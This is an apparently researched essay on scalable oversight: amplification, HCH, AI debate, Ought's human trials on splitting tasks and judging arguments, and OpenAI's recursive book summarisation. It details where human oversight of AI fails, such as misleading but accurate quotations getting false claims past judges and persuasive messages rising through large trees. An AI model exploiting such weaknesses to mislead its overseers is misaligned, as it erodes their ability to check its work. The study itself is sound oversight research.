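# Can complex ideas be broken into steps that people can check?

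## The question, and the two oversight methods that rest on it

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they could neither do nor grade themselves. Developers train current systems partly by having people compare or rate answers, then pushing the system towards the answers those people prefer. This method fails once the raters can no longer tell a right answer from a wrong one that reads well. Several proposals for that situation assume that a hard question can be split into small pieces and that an ordinary person can check each piece.

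*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, includes a hard question: "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" A physicist who works on the subject can answer it, but someone who has never studied it could not do so with fifteen minutes and a computer, or judge between two physicists who disagreed about the answer. If the answer comes from an AI system that knows more physics than anyone available, the layperson can only take the system's word for it.

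Suppose the system offers to break its answer into steps that the layperson can check. The offer bundles four claims together:

1. There exists an argument tree for the answer: a claim with the subclaims that support it, each with its own support, down to steps that a person can judge right or wrong in a short time without seeing the rest.
2. Somebody, human or machine, can find that tree.
3. The tree is short enough to read, or else reading a part of it gives good grounds for trusting the whole.
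4. Checking the tree leaves the person with some understanding of the answer.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. In Go, under rules that exclude draws and endless games, one of the two players must have a winning strategy from the empty board, but nobody has found it. Counting the primes below a sixty-digit number can be split into steps by testing one number at a time, but nobody could read all the steps. A clerk can confirm every sum in a company's accounts without learning how the company makes its money.

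Decomposition is also easy to confuse with simplification. Decomposing a question means splitting it into subquestions whose answers together determine the answer to the whole. Simplifying means restating something in fewer or more familiar terms, usually with some loss of content. "About a quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime" is a true simplification, but it fits a count of 25 and a count of 26 equally well, so it doesn't help someone decide between them. Splitting the count into the primes up to 50 and the primes from 51 to 100 doesn't make anything more familiar, but the two answers add up to the exact count. A decomposition can easily be many times longer than the question it splits up.

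### Amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a loop for training a model on questions that no person can answer alone.

A person receives a question, asks a copy of the model a subquestion, reads the reply, and then asks another copy another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person writes an answer to the original question. Training then adjusts the model to produce that answer by itself in one step. The improved model replaces the old one as the assistant, and the process repeats.

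At first the model's replies are random, so the person ignores them and answers only questions that are easy enough to answer unaided. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer a slightly harder question by breaking it into easy ones for the model, and the model learns to copy that answer too. At each stage, the person with the model's help is a little better than the model alone. Training brings the model up to that level, and the improved model then helps the person do better still. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies. Christiano and his co-authors expected this to take far less data than learning whole tasks.

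Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost divides further into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how this one differs. None of the answers determines how much extra money a shorter journey for one district is worth. The person makes that judgement when combining the answers, which is why Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the loop. There is no outside measure of a good transit system to train against, so training has to rely on how a person puts the considerations together.

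The assumption about decomposition is weaker here than it looks. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from and the loop can continue, even if the subquestions are inefficient, incomplete, or not the ones an expert would ask. Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often outperform their individual members despite office politics and clashing interests that copies of a model would not have.

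Their experiments tested something narrower, using five toy problems. In one, the model had to find where a particular object ends up after *k* shuffles, given a fixed way of shuffling 64 objects. This can be decomposed by finding where the object is after half the shuffles, then working out where the other half would move it from there. The models learned to solve all five problems almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers. They also needed far fewer examples from the expert, tens of thousands of decompositions compared with tens of millions of finished solutions. But the expert was a short program that split each problem by a rule the researchers had written in advance. The result therefore supports the training loop, given a decomposition that works, and Christiano and colleagues say it gives no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems.

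The finished model also answers in one go, without producing a tree of subquestions. The decomposition served only to generate training data, so the model may reach its answer by a route quite unlike the subquestions used to train it. If amplification works, the user gets an answer and a reason to trust the process behind it. The method does not try to give the user an understanding of the answer, which is the last of the four claims.

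### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

The loop approximates an idealised process, which Ought introduces as a thought experiment. In it, you have fifteen minutes and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Every copy is then given 100 assistants of its own, and so on. One layer of assistants makes a group of 101 people, two layers make 10,101, and three layers make just over a million. With three layers, the group works about 250,000 hours in total, though nobody works for more than fifteen minutes.

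Researchers call the unlimited version of this tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated it with the question of where to go on holiday. One copy looks up flight prices, another the climate of each place, another the travel restrictions, and the person at the top combines the reports. HCH is appealing for safety because every answer in the tree comes from a person who is trying to help. If amplification goes well, each round of training adds roughly one more layer to the tree that the model imitates.

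The factored cognition hypothesis is that recursive splitting into such a tree can reduce any task to parts small enough for a person to do. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later tutorial chapter of the same title, gives a more practical reason to want it to be true. If a system works through steps that people understand, they can supervise its reasoning directly rather than being limited to grading the final result.

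The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that for every question, there is some tree for the correct answer whose smallest parts a person can verify. The stronger form is that people can also find such a tree. HCH needs the stronger form because the people in it have to come up with the subquestions themselves. For example, the person given the supersymmetry question at the top of the tree must ask a useful question about supersymmetry without knowing what it is.

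There is a serious argument that people can't do this. As people learn a field, they get better at dividing up its problems and acquire new concepts, but everyone in HCH starts without that learning and stops after a few minutes. The reply is that a large enough tree could try enormous numbers of decompositions, most of them bad, and keep the good ones, and its reasoning need not resemble one person thinking. A tree that goes down 99 levels, with each person asking only two subquestions, contains about 10³⁰ people. Amplification would need only about a hundred rounds to imitate it if each round lost nothing in training. Nobody can run experiments at anything near that scale, so small human trials are weaker evidence than one would like, whatever their results.

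### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which the person doesn't have to find the subquestions. Two AI debaters, normally two copies of one model, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins, the other loses, and training rewards winning. After training, users can ask for an answer without a debate.

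The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and a model that trains against itself for long enough should learn to do that.

Their example is again a holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second statement would have chosen Bali, and one who stopped after the third would have chosen Alaska, both without knowing enough. The debate should end when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Nobody ever lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan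 summer. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer.

The judge sees a single path through the argument tree, and that path is supposed to stand for the rest. Barnes, talking to Filan, described one debater as holding the tree in its head while the other searches it for a bad leaf. If the searcher could look anywhere and still ended at a sound leaf, that is evidence about all the leaves, but only if the searcher is good at searching, a condition that matters a great deal later on. Unlike a competitive human debater, who loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, a debater here needs to refute only one point, because otherwise a long argument could not shrink to a short exchange.

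Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it, one correct and one false. They argued by revealing pixels one at a time to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Much of the gain came from making the lying program name a false digit in advance. When it could change its lie during the game, the classifier's accuracy was 74.4 per cent. The programs could not fake pixels the way people can make false claims, so the experiment shows only that honest selection among true facts beat dishonest selection.

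The same paper lists reasons why debate might fail with human judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Many conclusions rest on several lines of evidence that are each weak alone, but a debate pursues only one. Some arguments use words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues treated these as questions for experiment.

In amplification, the human (or the model that imitates the human) has to think of the revealing subquestion. Debate requires less of people in this respect because the opponent looks for it, and has every incentive to find it even if no human could. For example, to pick the best of 1,000 destinations by pairwise comparison, an amplification tree needs about ten layers. A debate needs only two statements, because if one debater names anything but the best place, the other names a better one. Irving and colleagues note that amplification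 can recover this advantage by training its questioner as an adversary too, which makes the two methods nearly the same.

### Counting primes

The clearest example of a debate that works is in arithmetic. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and 15 of them are below 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. The judge can add and has time to test one number for primality, but not a hundred.

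Alice must say how her total divides between the lower half and the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 26, which the judge can check, so at least one of them is false. Bob names the half where the false figure is. Alice divides that half in turn, and her new figures must add up to the one she has just given. One possible course of the debate is this:

| Halving | Alice's two counts | True counts | Bob names |
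|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 4 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 1 and 1 | 95–100 |
| 5 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 | 1 and 0 | 98–100 |
| 6 | 1 in 98–99, 0 at 100 | 0 and 0 | 98–99 |
| 7 | 0 at 98, 1 at 99 | 0 and 0 | 99 |

After seven halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 99 is prime. The judge notices that 99 is 9 times 11, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, such as the lower half at the start, but then Bob would have chosen that half instead. If she had claimed 25, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

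The first three of the four claims hold for this problem. A tree exists, the halving rule finds it, and one path through it is enough. The fourth claim barely holds, if at all, because the judge has learned that 26 is wrong and that 99 is composite, but knows no more than before about why there are 25 primes up to 100.

### The PSPACE result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer many questions besides those about primes. Their theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, debate with this judge gives the right answer to every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the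 question's length, however long it takes. Examples include finding the winner of a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and following a simulation through an exponential number of steps as long as the state at each step stays small.

The proof works up from simple cases. Write H for the judge and q for the question. If the judge decides alone, debate adds nothing. If one debater may offer a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle any question with a solution that is easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. With a second debater who may reply y, Alice wins if there is some x such that no reply y defeats it. Each further exchange adds another alternation:

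$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Amplification reaches the same class, because recursion to polynomial depth also solves exactly those problems.

A single all-powerful debater would be enough if the task had an exact mathematical definition. Complexity theorists have known since 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can verify anything in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this theorem fails when the computation has to consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box because we can obtain its verdicts but cannot write down how it works. Making two provers compete restores the power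 to verify. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework, modelling human judgement as an oracle that returns yes or no and aiming for debates that consult it as rarely as possible.

In theory, the judge can settle a debate about a long computation by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let Alice write out every step of the computation and let Bob either accept it or point to one faulty step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it depends on. For a computation with a million elementary steps, that comes to about 23 bits. They prove that any problem debate can decide efficiently can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional only to the logarithm of the question's length.

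Alice still had to write out the million steps, and sometimes that is impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes computations that are short in a form an AI system can judge but too long for the AI system to write out in a form a human can judge.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which matters in the prime example once the numbers are large. Alice and Bob can simply count the primes up to 100. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, a laptop could easily do the judge's part, which is to follow 200 halvings and test one number at the end. But Alice and Bob would have to know the true counts, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable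 models to solve everything in PSPACE. Experiments with people have tested how the game works when debaters have limited computing power, and the results were discouraging.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the sharpest objection to using the theorem as a guide to training, which is that a model in training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standard in advance and have to learn it from successive verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also do more harm in debate than in ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner's error rate settles towards the rate of wrong feedback. In some debate problems, a learner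 who would make ten mistakes under a perfect judge makes a number of mistakes proportional to ten times the number of wrong verdicts. These are constructed worst cases, and are little guide to how often such problems would arise in real training.

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people is best understood as computing power. No physical machine is likely to solve the hardest instances of problems that are intractable in general. When AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that nature actually produces. Barnes had told Filan that debate handles this kind of knowledge badly. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all the data the model was trained on. If the other debater disputes the rule, there may be no series of small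 steps that supports it, and the judge could check it only by going through all the data.

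## People working in short, isolated steps

The stronger form of the factored cognition hypothesis is a claim about people, so the obvious test is to have people do the steps. A few dozen volunteers working for a few minutes each can at least show where splitting a problem into steps starts to go wrong, though nobody can run the test with a million people. Ought ran a series of these small trials between 2018 and 2020.

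### Ten minutes per player

Ought (2018) ran a relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then someone who had seen none of the work took over the notes and code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website can confirm.

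In the relay, each player could read the entire puzzle and use the ten minutes however they liked. The work wasn't arranged in a tree, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide it up if nothing forced them to ask subquestions.

The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours, and solved four. This result is less bad than it looks, because the puzzles got little time. The average puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes, so the relay had roughly the time one person would have needed, with none added for handing over. Fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five turns. Nobody had the same players do the same puzzles alone, and according to Ought some of the players could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions.

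The individual chains are more informative than the total. In one, the players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. In another, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counts as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players, who had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, so 9876543210 would seem to lack a 9. That line was still there at the end of the chain. To find the error, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was hardly enough time to understand either.

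One player remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. This player's best turns began with a clear next step. For instance, a puzzle about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and anyone who can program can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The hypothesis depends on pieces like this. But somebody first has to work out, also within ten minutes, that the puzzle needs a fast primality test.

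Ought also found that players needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and started making the work easier for the next player, for example by restating the problem more simply or writing tests for the parts already done. Most players didn't take enough turns to learn this.

### From doing the work to checking it

In the same months, Ought tried real trees of questions, using a web application called Mosaic. In seven one-hour online sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations split questions into subquestions for each other. In six of the sessions, the questions came from the reading comprehension part of the SAT, the American university admissions test, and each person usually had 90 seconds for a piece of the work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so most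 questions were unfinished when the hour ended. Ought was confident that the group could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time, but suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part of factored cognition.

In 2019, Ought switched from having participants break up a task to having them break up the job of checking somebody else's answer. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question, there is little point in rebuilding that ability out of small steps. And the trees of steps needed to do anything interesting had turned out to be extremely large.

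The new trials were similar to debate. A judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters, which was shorter than the review. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to mislead, offered rival answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and neither expert could misquote the review. The experts also gave rival answers to each of these questions, and a different judge had to choose between them in the same way. The process could end only when a judge chose without asking any more questions.

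These trees could also grow very large. The most extreme one had 42 subquestions and took 22 people 195 assignments over more than two months, but it never produced an answer to the question at the top. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which saves work in the same way as letting Bob dispute just one half of Alice's primes.

Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge if enough people tried to win. Participants instead found tricks that suited album reviews and the rules of the game, but few that looked likely to work on anything else. This result bears on the second of the four claims, that somebody can find the tree. In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It planned to start again with very shallow trees and have its own staff work out the strategies.

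### Judging one step of an argument

The results of that plan came out in January 2020. Ought had an expert read a film review by the American critic Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument tree supporting the claim, whether they thought it true or false. At depth zero, the tree contains only the claim. At depth one, quotations from the review support the claim directly. At depth two, quotations support subclaims, which support the claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against each step.

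The judges saw one step at a time, without the review, and gave a percentage. Some estimated how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people judged every step. A single step that seemed unlikely was enough to fail the tree and reject its claim. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. The trees of depth two had 4.2 steps on average.

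Two settings turn the judges' percentages for a step into one verdict. The percentile determines which judge's percentage counts, from the most sceptical (low) to the most generous (high). The threshold is the minimum percentage for the step to pass. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The top three rows show the settings that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping precision above 0.8.

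| Depth of tree | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no argument) | 72 | 59% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At the best settings for depth two, judges who had not read the review accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. That is a respectable result, but choosing settings afterwards can make judges look more accurate than they are. The judges in the top row had no argument to go on, and when Ought asked people simply to guess, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Yet at some settings every claim accepted in that row was true, because only two were accepted.

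The last two rows show that the method is brittle. With the median judge and a threshold of 75 per cent, which seems a sensible choice to make in advance, accuracy after four steps of argument was 0.55. That was no better than accuracy with no argument, and rejecting every claim would have given 0.51.

The choice of settings can reverse the verdict on a step. Suppose four judges give one step 20, 65, 90 and 95 per cent, and four judges give another 30, 45, 60 and 70. At the best settings, the first step fails because one judge doubted it, even though most found it convincing, and the second passes because nobody went below 30. At the settings in either of the last two rows, the first passes and the second fails. The settings would matter little if judges mostly agreed, but their percentages for the same step varied widely, and on average they leaned towards believing whatever claim they saw,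 including false ones. A very low percentile also makes the verdict depend on how many people judge the step, since each extra judge is another chance of a low score. Some steps in this test had exactly four judgments and others had more.

People who see only one step can sometimes find the bad one. At the 25th percentile, nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one of the trees for true claims. But Ought could not show that trees of depth two did better than trees of depth one. I think this comparison is the most important in the test, because factored cognition depends on deeper trees being able to do what shallow ones can't.

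The rule that every step must pass also makes deeper trees more likely to be rejected even when they are sound. If judges independently accepted each sound step four times out of five, a sound tree of four steps would pass 41 per cent of the time, and a sound tree of twenty steps about one per cent. Deeper trees therefore need either far more reliable judges or a less strict rule.

Ought lists further weaknesses. Its own staff wrote the claims, with instructions to pick ones that a tree of depth two would support well. Judges of the deeper trees sometimes had more text to read. Many people judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought discarded their answers if they said this had influenced them.

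### Two false claims that got through

Ought also went through the mistakes one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true ones that failed. (This makes the accuracy 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 that Ought gives for the same settings.)

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who sees only these will probably picture teenagers. The critic meant immature people in their twenties, and the review makes this clear in several places, for instance by mentioning that one of them has graduated from college. But the opposing expert had 200 characters of quotation to work with, and the relevant context was scattered over a review that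 might run to 5,000. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probability. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole text, then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The quotation is accurate but misleading by itself. It simplifies the review, in the sense used earlier, by leaving out the part that decides the question.

The other case concerns a review of a film that China had banned. One expert claimed that the critic is glad the film's political statement reached the world in spite of the ban. The supporting subclaims were that the critic emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. A judge would tend to accept the claim after reading these subclaims, but none of them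 gives a reason to think the critic was glad to see the politics spread. In fact, the critic was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could point out that the argument was missing this step.

Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. Ought also thought that individual steps had been too complicated in eight of the nine, which means that those steps were not human-checkable in the sense the hypothesis requires.

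Both examples look fixable if the opposing expert could make claims and back them with quotations. "These characters are adults" would answer the example about the activists, and "nothing here says the politics was what pleased the critic" would answer the one about the film from China. Ought proposed this change but had not tried it. Some of the true claims that failed are harder to fix. One review praises a film by describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers, such as a traffic jam behind a smoking pickup truck and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence is strong evidence of whether the film is good, though the paragraph as a whole is plainly favourable. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases, but it is not obvious what the subclaims would be.

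### The dispute over what such trials prove

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay had failed as anyone with experience of office work would have predicted. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He reasoned that businesses have had strong incentives to learn how to divide up thinking, yet are still bad at it. For example, a business owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects a contract they draw up together to be worse than one written by an owner who knows both, even if they both do their honest best.

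An engineer who shared his doubts gave a reason for this. On a team designing a device, the best solution to a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises the customer never needed the feature. Ten people can find such solutions if they constantly explain things to each other until each understands much of the project, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

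Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he argues that supervising a powerful AI system would mean solving a great many hard problems, and that the attempt would fail if people couldn't split even one subproblem without losing something crucial. This is a strong objection to any scheme that has to do everything in small pieces. Amplification partly avoids it, because the person can give the model a hard-to-split subproblem whole. But then nobody has checked the model's answer to it, and these subproblems are probably the ones where checking matters most.

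He also worries about very large trees. Someone far down the tree might ignore the subquestion and send up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. This can happen even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions.

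Defenders reply that a tree of models differs from a company in important ways, such as the lack of office politics among copies. Wei Dai, who has his own doubts about HCH, pointed out that economists' models attribute most of organisations' inefficiency to people wanting different things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who did want the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He was more willing to accept another difference. If one model fills every position, developers need to work out and teach a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to train each new employee. In that case, he said, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

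The defenders' other main reply was that the enormous trees amplification is meant to imitate could use strategies that no small group could carry out. Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that people can always say a failing method might start to work at some enormous scale. One defender partly agreed, conceding that size helps only if a small tree of people with fifteen minutes each already does at least slightly better than one such person.

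That concession suggests a better way to judge the relay than the usual one. Amplification needs only a small gain in each round, so the test should be whether several people with ten minutes each do better than one person with ten minutes. Ought did not measure this, but most of the puzzles were too long for anyone to solve in a single turn, so even a few solutions would count slightly in favour of splitting if the players really built on each other's work. Wentworth had heard from a participant that they often didn't, and that in the end one strong player would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone. In at least one successful chain, the players did build on earlier work. Four solved puzzles are too few to show much more.

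The failures are equally weak evidence about whether splitting works. Before anyone had played the relay, one defender of factored cognition predicted that a puzzle that takes one person about five hours would take more than 250 hours in ten-minute turns, or about 1,500 players. The whole relay, with its 40 puzzles, took less than a fifth of that time. Its puzzles were mostly easier than his, but people on both sides would expect such a small trial to go badly, so the failures give neither side much reason to change their minds. The players were also inexperienced and the software was new, and either could have caused the failures even if the idea of splitting is sound.

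A success at this scale would not have shown that all complex ideas can be broken into steps people can check, either. If the film-review judges had been right every time, the test would have shown only that people can check short arguments about a page of plain English that they could have read in a few minutes. A supersymmetry argument needs concepts that the judge lacks, and the test didn't require judges to learn any new ones. Even if many problems split well, there could still be one that doesn't.

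A trial that showed accuracy rising steadily from depth one to depth five would have been more persuasive than either outcome, and Ought said it hoped to get there. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, had written earlier that larger experiments were necessary. But Ought stopped its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. Ought describes Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition in which language models, rather than people, carry out the steps. Dai later asked, in a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, whether anything further had come of the human trials, since the published ones did not seem very conclusive. Ought's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no later experiment of this kind with people.

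## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

Ought's volunteers did every step of a task themselves, which limited them to short texts and puzzles. OpenAI then ran a much larger project in which a model did nearly all the steps and people judged a sample of them. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, then the company's language model, to summarise entire books under the supervision of people who had not read them. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as the first large-scale experiment on supervising models whose work is hard to grade.

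Novels suit such a test because the main obstacle to judging a summary is the book's length. Anyone who has read a novel can judge a summary of it, but reading a book took the paid raters over 12 hours on average. The researchers could therefore train the model cheaply on parts of books, then pay for a few dozen full readings to check whether its summaries of whole books were good.

### From 200 passages to one summary

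A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program joins neighbouring summaries, the model summarises the result, and the process repeats until one summary remains. This is a special case of amplification in which nobody has to think of the subquestions, because each one asks for a summary of one part. The program uses a fixed rule to decide where to cut, choosing chapter breaks and blank lines where possible.

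GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and average about three-quarters of an English word.) The average book made about 200 passages of 600 tokens, or some 90,000 words. The first merge joined 10 to 13 summaries and later merges joined up to eight, so the tree for such a book looks roughly like this:

| Level | What the model reads each time | Summaries written | Maximum length of each |
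|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a passage of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 summaries from level 0 | 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 6 or 7 summaries from level 1 | 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 3 summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

That makes 224 summaries on four levels, and the last summary has room for fewer than two tokens per passage. Shorter works need fewer summaries. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then seven totalling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

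A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit. *BooookScore* (2023) did the same when it applied this recursive method to newer models, using prompts instead of special training. The preceding summaries can help the model with a passage that depends on something earlier in the book, as long as they mention it, but not with one that depends on something later.

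### Training from the bottom level up

Raters either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or compared two that the model had written. A second model learned to predict these comparisons, and the first was then trained to write summaries that the second predicted raters would prefer. Raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of important information. At higher levels, where the model was summarising earlier summaries, they could also favour summaries that described larger developments instead of listing events.

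Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised. At level 0 this was a page or two of the book, and at every other level it was a set of summaries, which the raters took as given even if the summaries contradicted each other.

Training began with passages from the openings of books. A rater can't sensibly judge a summary of summaries until the lower-level summaries are reasonably good, and the model's inputs at each level change whenever its summaries at the level below change. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, Wu and colleagues added the first merge, which covers the opening 10 to 13 passages, and later the whole tree.

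The models trained only on these openings did about as well on whole books as the models trained on whole trees. The openings make up about a twentieth of an average book, so the models had learned to summarise the rest of the book, and to merge summaries at two further levels, without being trained on either. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise only a small part of a task. But supervising the upper levels, where the method differs most from ordinary training, brought no measurable gain. The last model trained on whole trees did worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One possible cause is that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

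Raters took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time the raters took to produce about 100,000 comparisons and summaries, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

However, the raters saved time only because they didn't check the whole tree. One comparison for each of the 200 passages, at four minutes per comparison, would take more than 13 hours, which is no quicker than reading the book. Instead, the raters judged scattered pieces of many books, and the researchers relied on the trained model to do the rest equally well. The experiment therefore mainly tests the third of the four claims, that checking a part gives good grounds for trusting the whole.

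### What people who had read the books thought

GPT-3 had already learned a great deal about famous books from its training data. On a standard set of questions about stories, it matched or beat the best published systems on most measures without being given the stories or any summary of them. Wu and colleagues therefore tested their models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all published too late to be in the training data. Two raters read each book and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. When they compared two summaries by the models, they agreed on which was better nearly 80 per cent of the time.

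Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones. The model did best on non-fiction. All six non-fiction books were among the eleven with the highest average scores, perhaps because writers are more likely to state the point of a passage in history or memoir than the point of a scene in a novel.

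The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. People who saw only the input to each step rated the individual steps higher than people who had read the book rated the final summary.

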